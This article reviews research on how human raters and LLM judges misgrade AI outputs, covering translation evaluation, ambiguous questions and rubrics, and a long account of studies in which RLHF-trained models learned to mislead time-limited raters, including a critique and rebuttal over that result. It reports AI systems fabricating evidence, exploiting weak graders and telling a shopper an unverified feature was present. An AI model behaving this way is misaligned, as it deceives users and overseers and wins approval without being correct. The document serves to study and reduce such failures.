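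In these experiments, neither context nor expertise was enough alone. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk's professionals didn't significantly prefer the human translation on meaning until they saw whole articles, and Freitag and colleagues' crowdworkers saw little difference between human and machine translations even with whole documents. None of the experiments tested both professionals and crowdworkers with and without context, so they can't show how much of the distortion came from missing context, how much came from lack of expertise, or how much the two reinforce each other.

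### What raters see now

WMT has since adopted much of this advice. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe its 2025 evaluation in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. All test texts were originally written in the language the systems translated from. For most language pairs, raters marked minor and major errors and then scored each segment, typically a paragraph of about 100 words, from 0 to 100. They saw several segments of a document together. For speech, they could watch the original video, and for social media, they had screenshots of the conversation.

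For two language pairs, the organizers cut documents to at most 12 source sentences to avoid tiring the raters, and they split stories into chunks of that length. Raters could still miss a change in a character's name between chapters.

The raters also varied by language. Professional translators graded English to Japanese and Estonian, for example, while linguists, researchers and students graded English to Czech. For six target languages, including Ukrainian and Maasai, WMT used paid crowd workers who had performed well on the platform Toloka. They often agreed with each other more than professionals did. The correlation between raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, which three crowd workers graded, but 0.28 for Japanese, which 40 professionals graded. High agreement doesn't show that the crowd was more accurate, since raters who share an error also agree.

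Raters who see more context no longer reliably favour human translations. In 2025, the human translation was best or statistically tied for best in only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14. Raters in the earlier studies therefore seem to have preferred human translations because machine translation was weaker then, although the quality of human translations also varies.

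Context may matter less for grading today's systems because many can translate whole documents, whereas Microsoft's 2018 system translated each sentence separately. Kim (2025), in *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, argues that not all context influences raters' judgements, and that earlier estimates of how many sentences need context may be artefacts of the methods. But even if context rarely changes a grade, it can change a ranking when most of the changes lower the same system's grades. WMT's 2025 evaluation can't show how often this happens, because it had no comparison group of raters who saw isolated sentences.

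For its 2026 evaluation, WMT kept the document context, videos and screenshots and planned to show raters competing translations of the same text side by side (WMT, 2026). *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this format with professional translators, who graded nine machine translations and one human translation from English into Japanese. Raters took 54 seconds per segment when they saw three translations at once, down from 78 seconds when they saw one. The average difference between two raters' scores also fell, from 20 points out of 100 to 17.

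The human translation ranked fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. The difference could be chance, since its competitors were within about a point of it in the first ranking, but comparing translations might also help raters notice errors they would otherwise miss. A translation does get a slightly lower score when a much better one is on the screen, but WMT can spread this effect evenly by varying which translations appear together.

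## Unclear questions and instructions: raters who read the task differently

The raters who judged single translated sentences lacked text that researchers could easily have shown them. But when a user asks a chatbot "Is coffee good for you?", the information the rater lacks may not be written down anywhere. An answer about antioxidants and alertness might suit a healthy student but be bad advice for someone with high blood pressure. The rater has to guess who is asking and why. Two raters who guess differently can grade the same answer differently, even if they agree about coffee and about what makes a good answer.

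### Inventing a user for the question

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues call such questions underspecified. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), they studied 3,580 questions from five collections that developers use to compare chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the questions into overlapping types, classing 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, such as "What is the best team in the league?", which doesn't name the league or the sport.

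An open-ended question can still be clear, so the researchers also had three models judge whether each question needed more context. All three judged that 1,881 questions, or 53%, did. For each of these, a model wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For the coffee question, a follow-up might be "Do you have hypertension?" For a request to plan five days in Switzerland, one follow-up was whether the budget was economy, mid-range or luxury. The researchers kept only the follow-ups that all three models rated as important. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each, so that together the answers described a consistent, imaginary user.

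The researchers used these descriptions to compare three pairs of chatbots under three conditions:

- Neither the chatbots nor the raters saw the context.
- The chatbots answered the bare question, but the raters saw the context.
- The chatbots and the raters both saw the context.

For each pair, three people judged each of 100 questions in each condition, and five LLM judges graded the pair too. All could call a tie. Raters who saw the context also had a more structured task. People first marked whether each answer met each of the imaginary user's needs, and the LLM judges were told to check the same thing and choose the answer that used more of the context.

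### Agreement and rankings

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of raters who sided with the majority on each question, and reported that context raised it by 3 to 10 percentage points. The evidence is much stronger for LLM judges, whose agreement rose significantly in all six comparisons (two conditions with context for each of three pairs), than for people. Human agreement also rose in all six, by 2.7 to 8.7 points, but only the largest increase was statistically significant.

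People agreed surprisingly little without context, with 66% to 71% siding with the majority, depending on the pair. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on this measure, or 63% if they also called a tie a third of the time.

Context also changed some rankings. The table shows how often the majority preferred each model when GPT-4o was compared with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The remaining questions were ties.

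| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | LLM judges: GPT-4o | LLM judges: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Raters only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Chatbots and raters | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

Both groups preferred Gemini when no one had context and GPT-4o when both the chatbots and the raters had it. But the chatbots wrote new answers for the last condition, so part of that change reflects how well each one used the context. The middle row is a better test of rater misunderstanding because its answers are the same as in the first row. In that row, the LLM judges switched to GPT-4o, but people still preferred Gemini. In the other two pairs, adding context to identical answers also changed which model the LLM judges preferred but not which one people preferred, although the LLM judges had started out almost evenly split in one of these pairs.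 With at most 100 questions per pair, a moderate shift in people's preferences could easily have gone undetected.

GPT-4o sorted the raters' written explanations into those about an answer's surface, such as its style, tone or length, and those about its content, such as correctness or relevance. Surface reasons were 5 to 7 percentage points less common with context, perhaps because raters who don't know what a user needs fall back on how an answer looks. However, LLM judges given context were also told to mention which parts of it the better answer had used, which would make surface reasons rarer anyway. The checklist could similarly have raised agreement just by giving everyone the same things to count.

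### Who the invented user leaves out

A chatbot also has to make assumptions about the user when a question lacks context. To find out which users GPT-4o's default answers suited, Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant the answers were to different kinds of people. The answers seemed to suit users with a basic understanding of the subject better than experts, and Western, middle-to-high-income, and young or middle-aged users better than others. The researchers compared Gemini's ratings with human ratings for three of these attributes, using 25 questions for each. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is weakly supported.

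These defaults could produce a shared error, because raters who resemble the assumed user may not notice that an answer assumes anything. Most of the human raters in this study came from the US and UK.

Supplying context can also create a shared error, because the context is a guess. In a check of 154 questions, people considered about 76% of the follow-ups important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. The imaginary users are therefore plausible, but the person who really asked about coffee might have normal blood pressure and be worried about sleep. If every rater gets the same wrong description, they may agree more without getting any closer to the grades they would give if they knew who had asked. Testing whether they got closer would require context from the people who wrote the questions.

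The method is easier to justify when the aim is to measure how well a chatbot serves a particular kind of user. A rater who knows that the imaginary user has hypertension isn't guessing about that user. The results apply to real users as a whole only if the imaginary users resemble them.

### Asking about a fact or about a rule

Even when the item is clear, a grade depends on which question the rater thinks they are answering. Suppose a developer wants to detect photos that break a dress code banning short skirts. The developer could ask raters whether each outfit breaks the code, or ask whether it includes a short skirt and count every yes as a violation. Logically, both questions should give the same result.

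Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rules, each of which banned anything with at least one of three features. The apartment pet code, for example, banned dogs that were large, not well groomed or aggressive-looking. The other rules covered office or school clothing, school meals and comments on an online forum. The researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments for each rule and recruited 3,373 crowdworkers across the four rules through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

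One group of raters saw only the questions about features, and the researchers worked out from their answers whether each item broke the rule. Another group read the rule, decided whether each item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. Twenty people in each group rated every item.

Raters who judged the rule directly found fewer violations than raters who judged features. On average, the share whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The two groups differed significantly on 38% of individual meals but only 3.5% of comments. The figure was 63% for meals on which the raters who judged features were divided. Raters who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features.

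Missing context didn't fully explain this gap. A skirt may seem shorter if you picture it in an office, so the researchers told a third group what the features were for, such as deciding whether a dog "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". This group's answers still differed significantly from those of the raters who judged the rule. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference. The order of the questions didn't explain the gap either, nor did asking about compliance instead of violation.

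Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation can harm someone in a way that a wrong description of a dog doesn't. If so, the gap partly reflects the raters' values. They may have understood their questions, in which case it is the developer who misunderstands, by reading "this dog is large" as "this dog should be banned". But the third group's instructions didn't tell them that a yes would count as a violation, and some of them might have answered differently if they had known.

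The choice of question affected models trained on the answers. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of the rule. Classifiers trained on the feature answers were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations in all four settings. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as they would from adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the training data. For comments, switching to direct judgments of the rule improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, although these results varied a lot between training runs.

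The researchers chose items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photos and comments. None of the experiments used AI outputs, but the same thing could happen if a developer asked raters whether a chatbot's reply contained medical advice and then counted every yes as a breach of policy.

### Instructions with more than one reading

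Experts can also disagree about instructions they have read carefully. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examines how Thai bar exam essays are marked. Three examiners and three LLM judges agreed about which legal citation a candidate had left out, but the marking regulations didn't specify which band of marks such an answer belonged in. On all three disputed answers, one examiner chose the strict reading, the other two placed the answer in the upper band, and the LLM judges gave marks in between. Each rater was consistent, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the split. Both readings fit the regulations, so no one can say which examiner misunderstood them.

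Forcing raters to choose one option can hide this kind of ambiguity. Suppose 100 raters have to mark a comment as toxic or not toxic, and 50 choose each option. Half of them may be sure that it is toxic and the other half sure that it isn't, or all 100 may think that the instructions allow either answer and pick one arbitrarily. The grades would be the same in both cases. If raters could also choose "maybe", all 100 would choose it in the second case, and the developer would know to fix the instructions.

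Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how well developers select an LLM judge when they use forced choices, which make raters pick one answer even if several seem reasonable. People and LLMs can resolve the same ambiguity differently, so a model may match people's forced choices poorly while agreeing with them about which answers are reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, the judge selected using forced choices sometimes performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected when raters could mark every answer they considered reasonable.

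### How closely LLM judges follow instructions

Researchers can test how an LLM judge uses its instructions by rewording them and having it grade the same outputs again. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2024), using eight collections of human-graded text. They asked the models simply to rate an output's quality, then to rate a named criterion such as coherence, and then to use a full rubric that defined the criterion and described each score.

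The full rubric added surprisingly little to agreement with human scores. GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with human scores at 0.414 under the simplest instruction, 0.468 with the name of the criterion and 0.469 with the full rubric. Llama 3 8B, a small model, improved from 0.294 to 0.352 when it got the full rubric instead of just the name, but Phi-3 Medium fell from 0.367 to 0.334. One possible explanation is that models already use "coherence" much as people do, so the definition is redundant. Another is that they largely ignore the definition and grade as they usually do.

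In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the rating scale to detect judges that score out of habit instead of following the rubric. They made 1 mean excellent and 5 mean poor, and left the rest of the rubric unchanged. A judge that follows the rubric should give a 1 to an output that it previously gave a 5. The researchers converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6 and counted how often they matched the originals. Because models don't always repeat their own scores, the researchers also ran the original rubric twice for comparison.

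On news summaries, GPT-4o mini repeated its score 90% of the time under the same rubric but only 65% of the time after the reversal. The newer GPT-5.4's match rate fell only from 86% to 82% on the summaries, but from 74% to 59% on chatbot replies scored on a ten-point scale. Across seven judges and five collections of outputs, reversal lowered the match rate in 34 of 35 combinations, and in 30 of them by more than 2 percentage points. This measure treats a one-point change the same as a complete inversion, so it can't show how badly a judge misread the scale.

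Kim and colleagues recommend grading in both directions and averaging the results, which makes the grade depend less on the direction of the scale without reducing agreement with human judgements. But averaging doesn't produce the right grade if the judge misses the reversal. If the judge gives an excellent answer 5 under both rubrics, the average is 3, because the 5 under the reversed rubric converts to 1.

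LLM judges can also score each criterion and then disregard those scores in their overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare chatbot replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The five scores left 26% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, and up to 90% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning turned off. The conciseness scores had little effect on the overall verdicts. Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate, because the judges were told to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, and one formula for all subjects can't fully capture that.

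More recent judges seem to depend much more on being given the right answer than on detailed criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. On twelve of the questions, he gave the judges first the full rubric, then only the official answer, and finally neither.

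| What the judges had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the judges. Without the official answer, the judges also gave higher scores, by 7% of full marks. They could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but did much worse on questions they could check only against the official answer.

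The judges therefore mostly lacked facts, which elaborate instructions can't replace. Lin had no human markers, so his figures show how consistently the judges graded, not how well they matched an examiner. His result also means that grades depend heavily on the official answer, which is a problem if that answer requires details the question never mentioned. The judges gave all six essay writers nearly the same marks, even with a rubric of up to 26 levels or an official answer. Either the essays were equally good, or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

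Superficial changes, such as formatting or paraphrasing, can also cause judges to fail. *Judge Reliability Harness* reports such failures in preliminary tests of four judges on four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all four.

### Examples, checks and flags

Developers can show raters worked examples, check that they understand the task and let them flag unclear cases. These precautions are sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how much each improves grades.

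The evidence that examples help comes mainly from LLM judges. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, agreement rose when humans guided the LLMs that labelled the data, and rose again when the LLMs also received relevant labelled examples. This combination did better than either humans or LLMs alone. The project's trained human raters still repeatedly encountered pairs that were too ambiguous or context-dependent to judge confidently.

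Another approach is to settle what each criterion means before an LLM judge starts grading. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) did this and also required the judge to support its scores with evidence from the text. Scores then changed less when the researchers reworded or reordered the criteria, although the improvement varied between models and datasets.

For human raters, a comprehension check has to test more than attention. A rater who thinks the longest eulogy should win can pass every attention test, but may reveal the mistake when asked to explain a choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a collection of human preferences that was gathered using both methods. Raters completed a training phase and later had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed multiple checks.

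That number shows that the checks caught people, but not how much better the remaining grades were. Malaviya and colleagues also trained their human raters and gave them feedback before they started, but since everyone received the training, the results can't show whether it helped. If the person reviewing the explanations accepts only one reading of an ambiguous instruction, the checks may also remove raters who understood it in another reasonable way.

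A flag or a "maybe" option lets raters report ambiguity. The best evidence that this helps comes from simulations in an earlier version of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues. When simulated raters could record that both answers were reasonable, one rating per item was as useful for choosing an LLM judge as three without that option. Real raters might overuse "maybe" to avoid difficult decisions, which the simulations don't capture.

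Developers handle flagged tasks differently. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), another collection of human preferences, raters could flag prompts that required coding skills or a language outside their assignment, and flagged prompts went unrated. Gemini's contractors, by contrast, were told not to skip specialized prompts. For *UrduMMLU* (2026), a test of language models in Urdu, the organizers demonstrated each type of flag on real questions in a live training session. Raters could flag a question or mark themselves unsure, and reviewers used the flags to resolve problems.

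Having a reviewer clarify an unclear task takes more work than skipping it, but skipping could remove many ordinary questions. If raters had skipped every question that Malaviya and colleagues' three models classified as needing more context, they would have left more than half ungraded.

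## Long stories and programs checked in minutes: a result and the dispute over it

A rater who has a clear question and all the text needed to answer it can still misgrade an output for lack of time to read the text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to check an AI's answer about a story of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, a common estimate for silent reading, a rater can read about a fifth of the story in that time, and has to search for the right passage or trust the AI's account of the rest.

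Wen and colleagues studied what RLHF does to a model's outputs when graders are easy to convince. They found that raters approved of more outputs after training, but the outputs were not correct more often. A year later, other researchers looked at the code and argued that mistakes in the training set-up had probably produced much of the effect.

### Approval before and after training

The stories came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset in which people with no time limit had settled the correct answers. A model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to each question and wrote an argument for its choice. A second model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests.

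For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model. One used a general reward model, based on 38,716 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts. The other used a task-specific reward model, based on people's verdicts on arguments about the stories. For the programs, they rewarded the model whenever a program passed the problem's two easiest tests. They intended this reward to imitate raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It did so fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two raters.

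The researchers then had people grade outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. For the stories, they hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the whole story next to the model's answer. For the programs, they hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

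| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval is the share of outputs that raters judged correct. The share that was actually correct barely changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison fair, but the rates may not hold for all wrong outputs.

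The other columns cover all outputs, and they are enough to work out which way the raters' errors ran. Every mistaken verdict either approves a wrong output or rejects a correct one. If FP and FN are the shares of all outputs that meet these two fates, then

error rate = FP + FN
approval − correctness = FP − FN

With the general reward model, the error rate rose by 7.4 points, approval rose by 9.4 and correctness fell by 1.8. FP therefore rose by (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points, while FN fell by 1.9. For the programs, if correctness stayed level, FP rose by about 14 points and FN hardly changed. The task-specific reward model differs from both cases because FN also rose, by about 5 points on the same assumption, while FP rose by about 11. Raters therefore rejected more correct answers as well.

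That last group of raters was wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, so random carelessness can't explain the error rate.

### Raters who tried and were still wrong

Wen and colleagues tried to prevent careless grading. They hired 45 people for the stories and 20 for the programs, gave each ten practice items, and dismissed those who cheated, were careless or agreed with whatever the model argued. Story raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The students checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

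Most raters shared the error, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% with the programs, although the last group had only ten students.

On the stories, the trained model's arguments were more consistent than before, and the evidence it made up looked more relevant to the question. More raters became completely sure of wrong answers. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to follow, so the students relied on their own few tests, which those programs often passed. In both tasks, the raters wanted correct outputs but misjudged whether the output was correct. The untimed readers' answers and the full set of tests are therefore reasonable substitutes for the grades that informed raters would give.

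The study can't show how much of the error came from the time limit, because Wen and colleagues never varied it. Some raters might have made mistakes even with an hour. Raters were already wrong on about two in five story questions before RLHF began.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained models on true correctness instead of imitations of human grades, and had people rate the outputs for 160 of the 250 items. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Raters often said they were unsure about the stories, because the model hadn't been trained to write a convincing argument. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the effect, since the model became more misleading when it could earn its reward by appearing correct.

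### What the reward model had not read

Wen and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and described it as a study of a standard RLHF pipeline. On 1 December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed that description in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They had planned to build on the study and started by rerunning its code for the story questions with the general reward model.

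At first they got the same result: reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues released already favored one letter, answering B to 88.5% of the questions. A model that bases its answers on the story should not favor one letter this heavily.

Two omissions in the code could explain this. Both reward models, general and task-specific, received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of the story, roughly a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the questions, it judged that 86% to 88% did not. GPT-4o is a usable judge here because it chose the correct answer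 more than 90% of the time when it had the full story.

So for most questions the model had to guess, and then defend its guess to a grader that could not look anything up and therefore could not distinguish an invented quotation from a real one. Partial observation also misled the raters of the robot hand, but here the model in training was missing information too. The missing text affected what the model learned to write. The people in the final study had the whole story on their screens and three minutes to check the model's answers.

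The paper mentioned neither omission. Chandna and colleagues consider them bugs that a commercial developer would fix, and expect that they inflated the results.

They had fewer objections to the programming task. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward came from running the program on real tests, so no reward model had to score text missing from its input. Its weakness was that it used two easy tests, which cover very little, like the tests a hurried student writes.

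### Putting the story back

Chandna and colleagues then retrained the story model with the general reward model and the full text. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts far more. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original had to answer first and then justify its answer. They instructed the reward model to weigh the evidence critically and described a check that marks whether each quotation matches the story.

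This time, accuracy rose to about 70%. The post gives two versions of the increase, from 49% to 72% (23 points) in one place and from 36% to 70% (34 points) in another. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the 36% figure probably counts unfinished replies as wrong. The researchers do mention that, early in training, the model sometimes ran out of space before it reached an answer. The original model had gone from about 52% to 50%.

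Because they had changed several things at once, they did one more run with the new model and prompts but with the text missing, as in the original code.

| Story text during training | Model and prompts | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None for the reward model, about a tenth for the trained model | Original | Fell from about 52% to 50% |
| None for the reward model, shortened for the trained model | New | Stayed close to chance |
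| Full text for both | New | Rose to 70–72% |

The last two rows differ in the text, which accounted for about 20 points of accuracy. This large effect is the best evidence in the critique.

The text was missing in both of the first two rows, but accuracy fell only in the first, which used the original model and prompts. This contradicts Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, by which they mean that the reward rose while accuracy fell. Something about Llama 2 or the old prompts must have mattered too, but they did not test the two separately. They couldn't run the original model with the full story because the average story is too long for Llama 2.

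The fall matters little, though. It was only about two points, and Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose without any gain in correctness. A model whose accuracy stays near chance while its reward rises could fit that finding just as well. Testing whether the middle model had become more convincing would require human raters, and Chandna and colleagues didn't recruit any.

The text shown to the model and the text shown to its grader also changed together. A model that has read a tenth of a story will get most questions wrong however well informed its grader is, so the 20 points can't be attributed to the grader alone. To isolate the effect of an uninformed grader, someone would have to give the model the full story in training and withhold it from the reward model. That model could answer correctly, but it would get no extra reward for doing so unless correct answers happened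 to be easier to argue for.

There is also some reason to doubt the critique's suggestion that shortening the stories made learning impossible. The story model became more accurate when Wen and colleagues rewarded it for answers that were actually correct. If they shortened the stories in that run too, the model must have learned from clues other than the missing text, perhaps the wording of the options.

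### Was the missing text a bug?

Wen and colleagues replied in the December 2025 version of the critique. They said they had deliberately left the story out of the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Earlier experiments in which AI systems debated before a judge had hidden the text from the judge for similar reasons. They said the shortened stories reflected a common limitation of popular training software, which the largest companies can avoid but many others can't. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, because they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

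Their own figures give the first point some support. Before RLHF, raters given three minutes with a long story were wrong on 41% to 43% of the questions, not far from the 50% they would have got wrong by guessing.

But raters who have the story can search it for a quotation. The judges in the earlier debate experiments couldn't read the story, but they had a tool that confirmed which quotations were genuine. The reward model had neither the story nor the tool, so it had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. A pipeline whose grader never receives the document that the answers are about is hard to defend as "standard". The reply also explains the choice only for the task-specific reward model, while Chandna and colleagues had tested the general one. A reader of the original paper could not have known about any of this.

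Described correctly, the human results still show that a model trained against a grader that can't check its claims can become better at convincing people who have little time to check them. This wasn't guaranteed, because an argument that a reward model scores highly might have looked absurd to a teacher with the story open in front of her. The results don't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect would be as large with a grader that had read the story.

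Chandna and colleagues' evidence supports a different claim, that a model learns to answer correctly when both it and its grader have the text. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They examined one of the three settings and say that a limited computing budget kept them from doing more, since each run occupied eight high-end graphics chips for about three days. The 70% accuracy also doesn't settle whether people would be misled, because raters might accept the roughly three in ten wrong answers as readily as they accepted wrong answers in the original study.

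### Graders that have the text and still fail

Nobody appears to have rerun the human study with the story restored, so evidence on whether the text is enough has to come from other experiments. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as judges of answers about long documents. On texts under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was right almost every time. At 4,000 tokens, a little less than the average QuALITY story, all four were less accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

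Scores below chance suggest a problem besides poor reading, and Tang and colleagues found that judges often failed to give their verdict in the required format. Others ignored the document or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. Extra training on long documents helped. The reward model that Chandna and colleagues used evidently got enough from the full stories to be useful, but a developer can't assume that a grader used a text just because it was in the input.

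Graders can also fail on short questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 family on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole written solution, but it could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself. As training went on, its grades kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked at about 73% and then declined. Training exploited the judge's limited ability, much as it exploited the reward model's missing text in the story experiment. Adding a second AI to criticize each solution kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer.

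A follow-up to the programming result was more encouraging. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short Python tasks. One version rewarded programs for passing the about three tests that normally come with each task, and the other for passing about a hundred automatically generated tests. After 400 training steps, the main model's scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 percentage points between the two versions.

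The weak tests did reward bad programs. Zhang inspected all 2,821 of the main model's rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests and found that about 48% were wrong, while the others had failed because of quirks in the tests. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set was as high at the start of training as at the end. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and training on weak tests didn't teach them to make more.

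Zhang's result shows that a grader with blind spots won't always produce a model that exploits them, at least with small models and short training runs. It doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' result, because they used harder problems and models about five times as large, and rewarded programs for passing only the two easiest tests available. They also measured whether people were fooled, which Zhang did not.

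*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that several misleading strategies, including making up evidence, became much more common in models rewarded almost entirely for how far they shifted a reader's belief, with no reward for being right. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar combination after RLHF. Evaluators gave more than 80% of replies the top rating, and unverified claims and other misleading language also became more frequent.

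### Making work easier to check

More time might help raters, but only if they spend it checking. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions using an AI's predictions, shown with or without an explanation. Explanations made them follow the AI more often, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down considerably, without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it fits the finding that the students spent longer on the trained model's programs and made more mistakes.

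Training a model on perfectly accurate grades won't necessarily help hurried raters either. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model got more answers right, but its solutions became so unlike human ones that people with limited time struggled to evaluate them.

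The researchers then tried rewarding solutions for being both correct and convincing to a smaller model, the verifier. They trained the verifier on the true answers, and trained the larger model in a second role, writing wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. As the wrong solutions improved, the verifier had to learn to catch them. Over several rounds, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the honest solutions but worse at spotting errors in the deliberately misleading ones. The model also solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers.

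The method needs correct answers for at least some problems, because without them the verifier couldn't learn which convincing solutions are wrong. If the verifier couldn't see the problem, Kirchner and colleagues would again have been rewarding whatever sounded right.

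## Shopping advice rated before and after the outcome is known

With more time, the raters in Wen and colleagues' study could have found the right passage in the story or written better tests for the program. Extra time wouldn't help someone who has just ordered a television on a chatbot's advice and has to rate the chatbot before the television arrives. The rating depends on how the buyer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation.

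*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", compared chatbots trained on such immediate ratings with chatbots trained on hindsight ratings, which raters give after seeing an output's consequences.

### The shop and its scores

In the main experiment, an imaginary shop offers three versions of a product such as a TV, each with a price. The chatbot has a list that marks eight features of each version as present, absent or unspecified. The shopper needs one particular feature but can't see the list, so they have to ask the chatbot. In some variants of the experiment, the shopper can see the prices. After the conversation, the shopper buys one of the three versions or nothing.

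Liang and colleagues score the result with a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. For a suitable purchase, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one conversation, the TVs cost $1,807, $1,475 and $953, and the shopper needed one that could play 3D films. The first two could, but the chatbot had no information about the third. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed all three could, and the shopper bought the cheapest. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said the third TV's 3D capability was not specified, and the shopper bought the $1,475 TV. If the cheapest TV can't play 3D films, the shopper who bought it scores −1, and the shopper who paid $1,475 scores 1,475/1,475, or 1. Buying the most expensive TV would have scored 1,475/1,807, or 0.82.

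### Foresight value and hindsight value

A shopper who rates the chatbot straight away is in effect reporting a foresight value, which is how well they expect things to turn out. The hindsight value replaces the shopper's expectations with a source that the conversation can't affect. In simplified notation,

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · U(s, z)
hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s, z)

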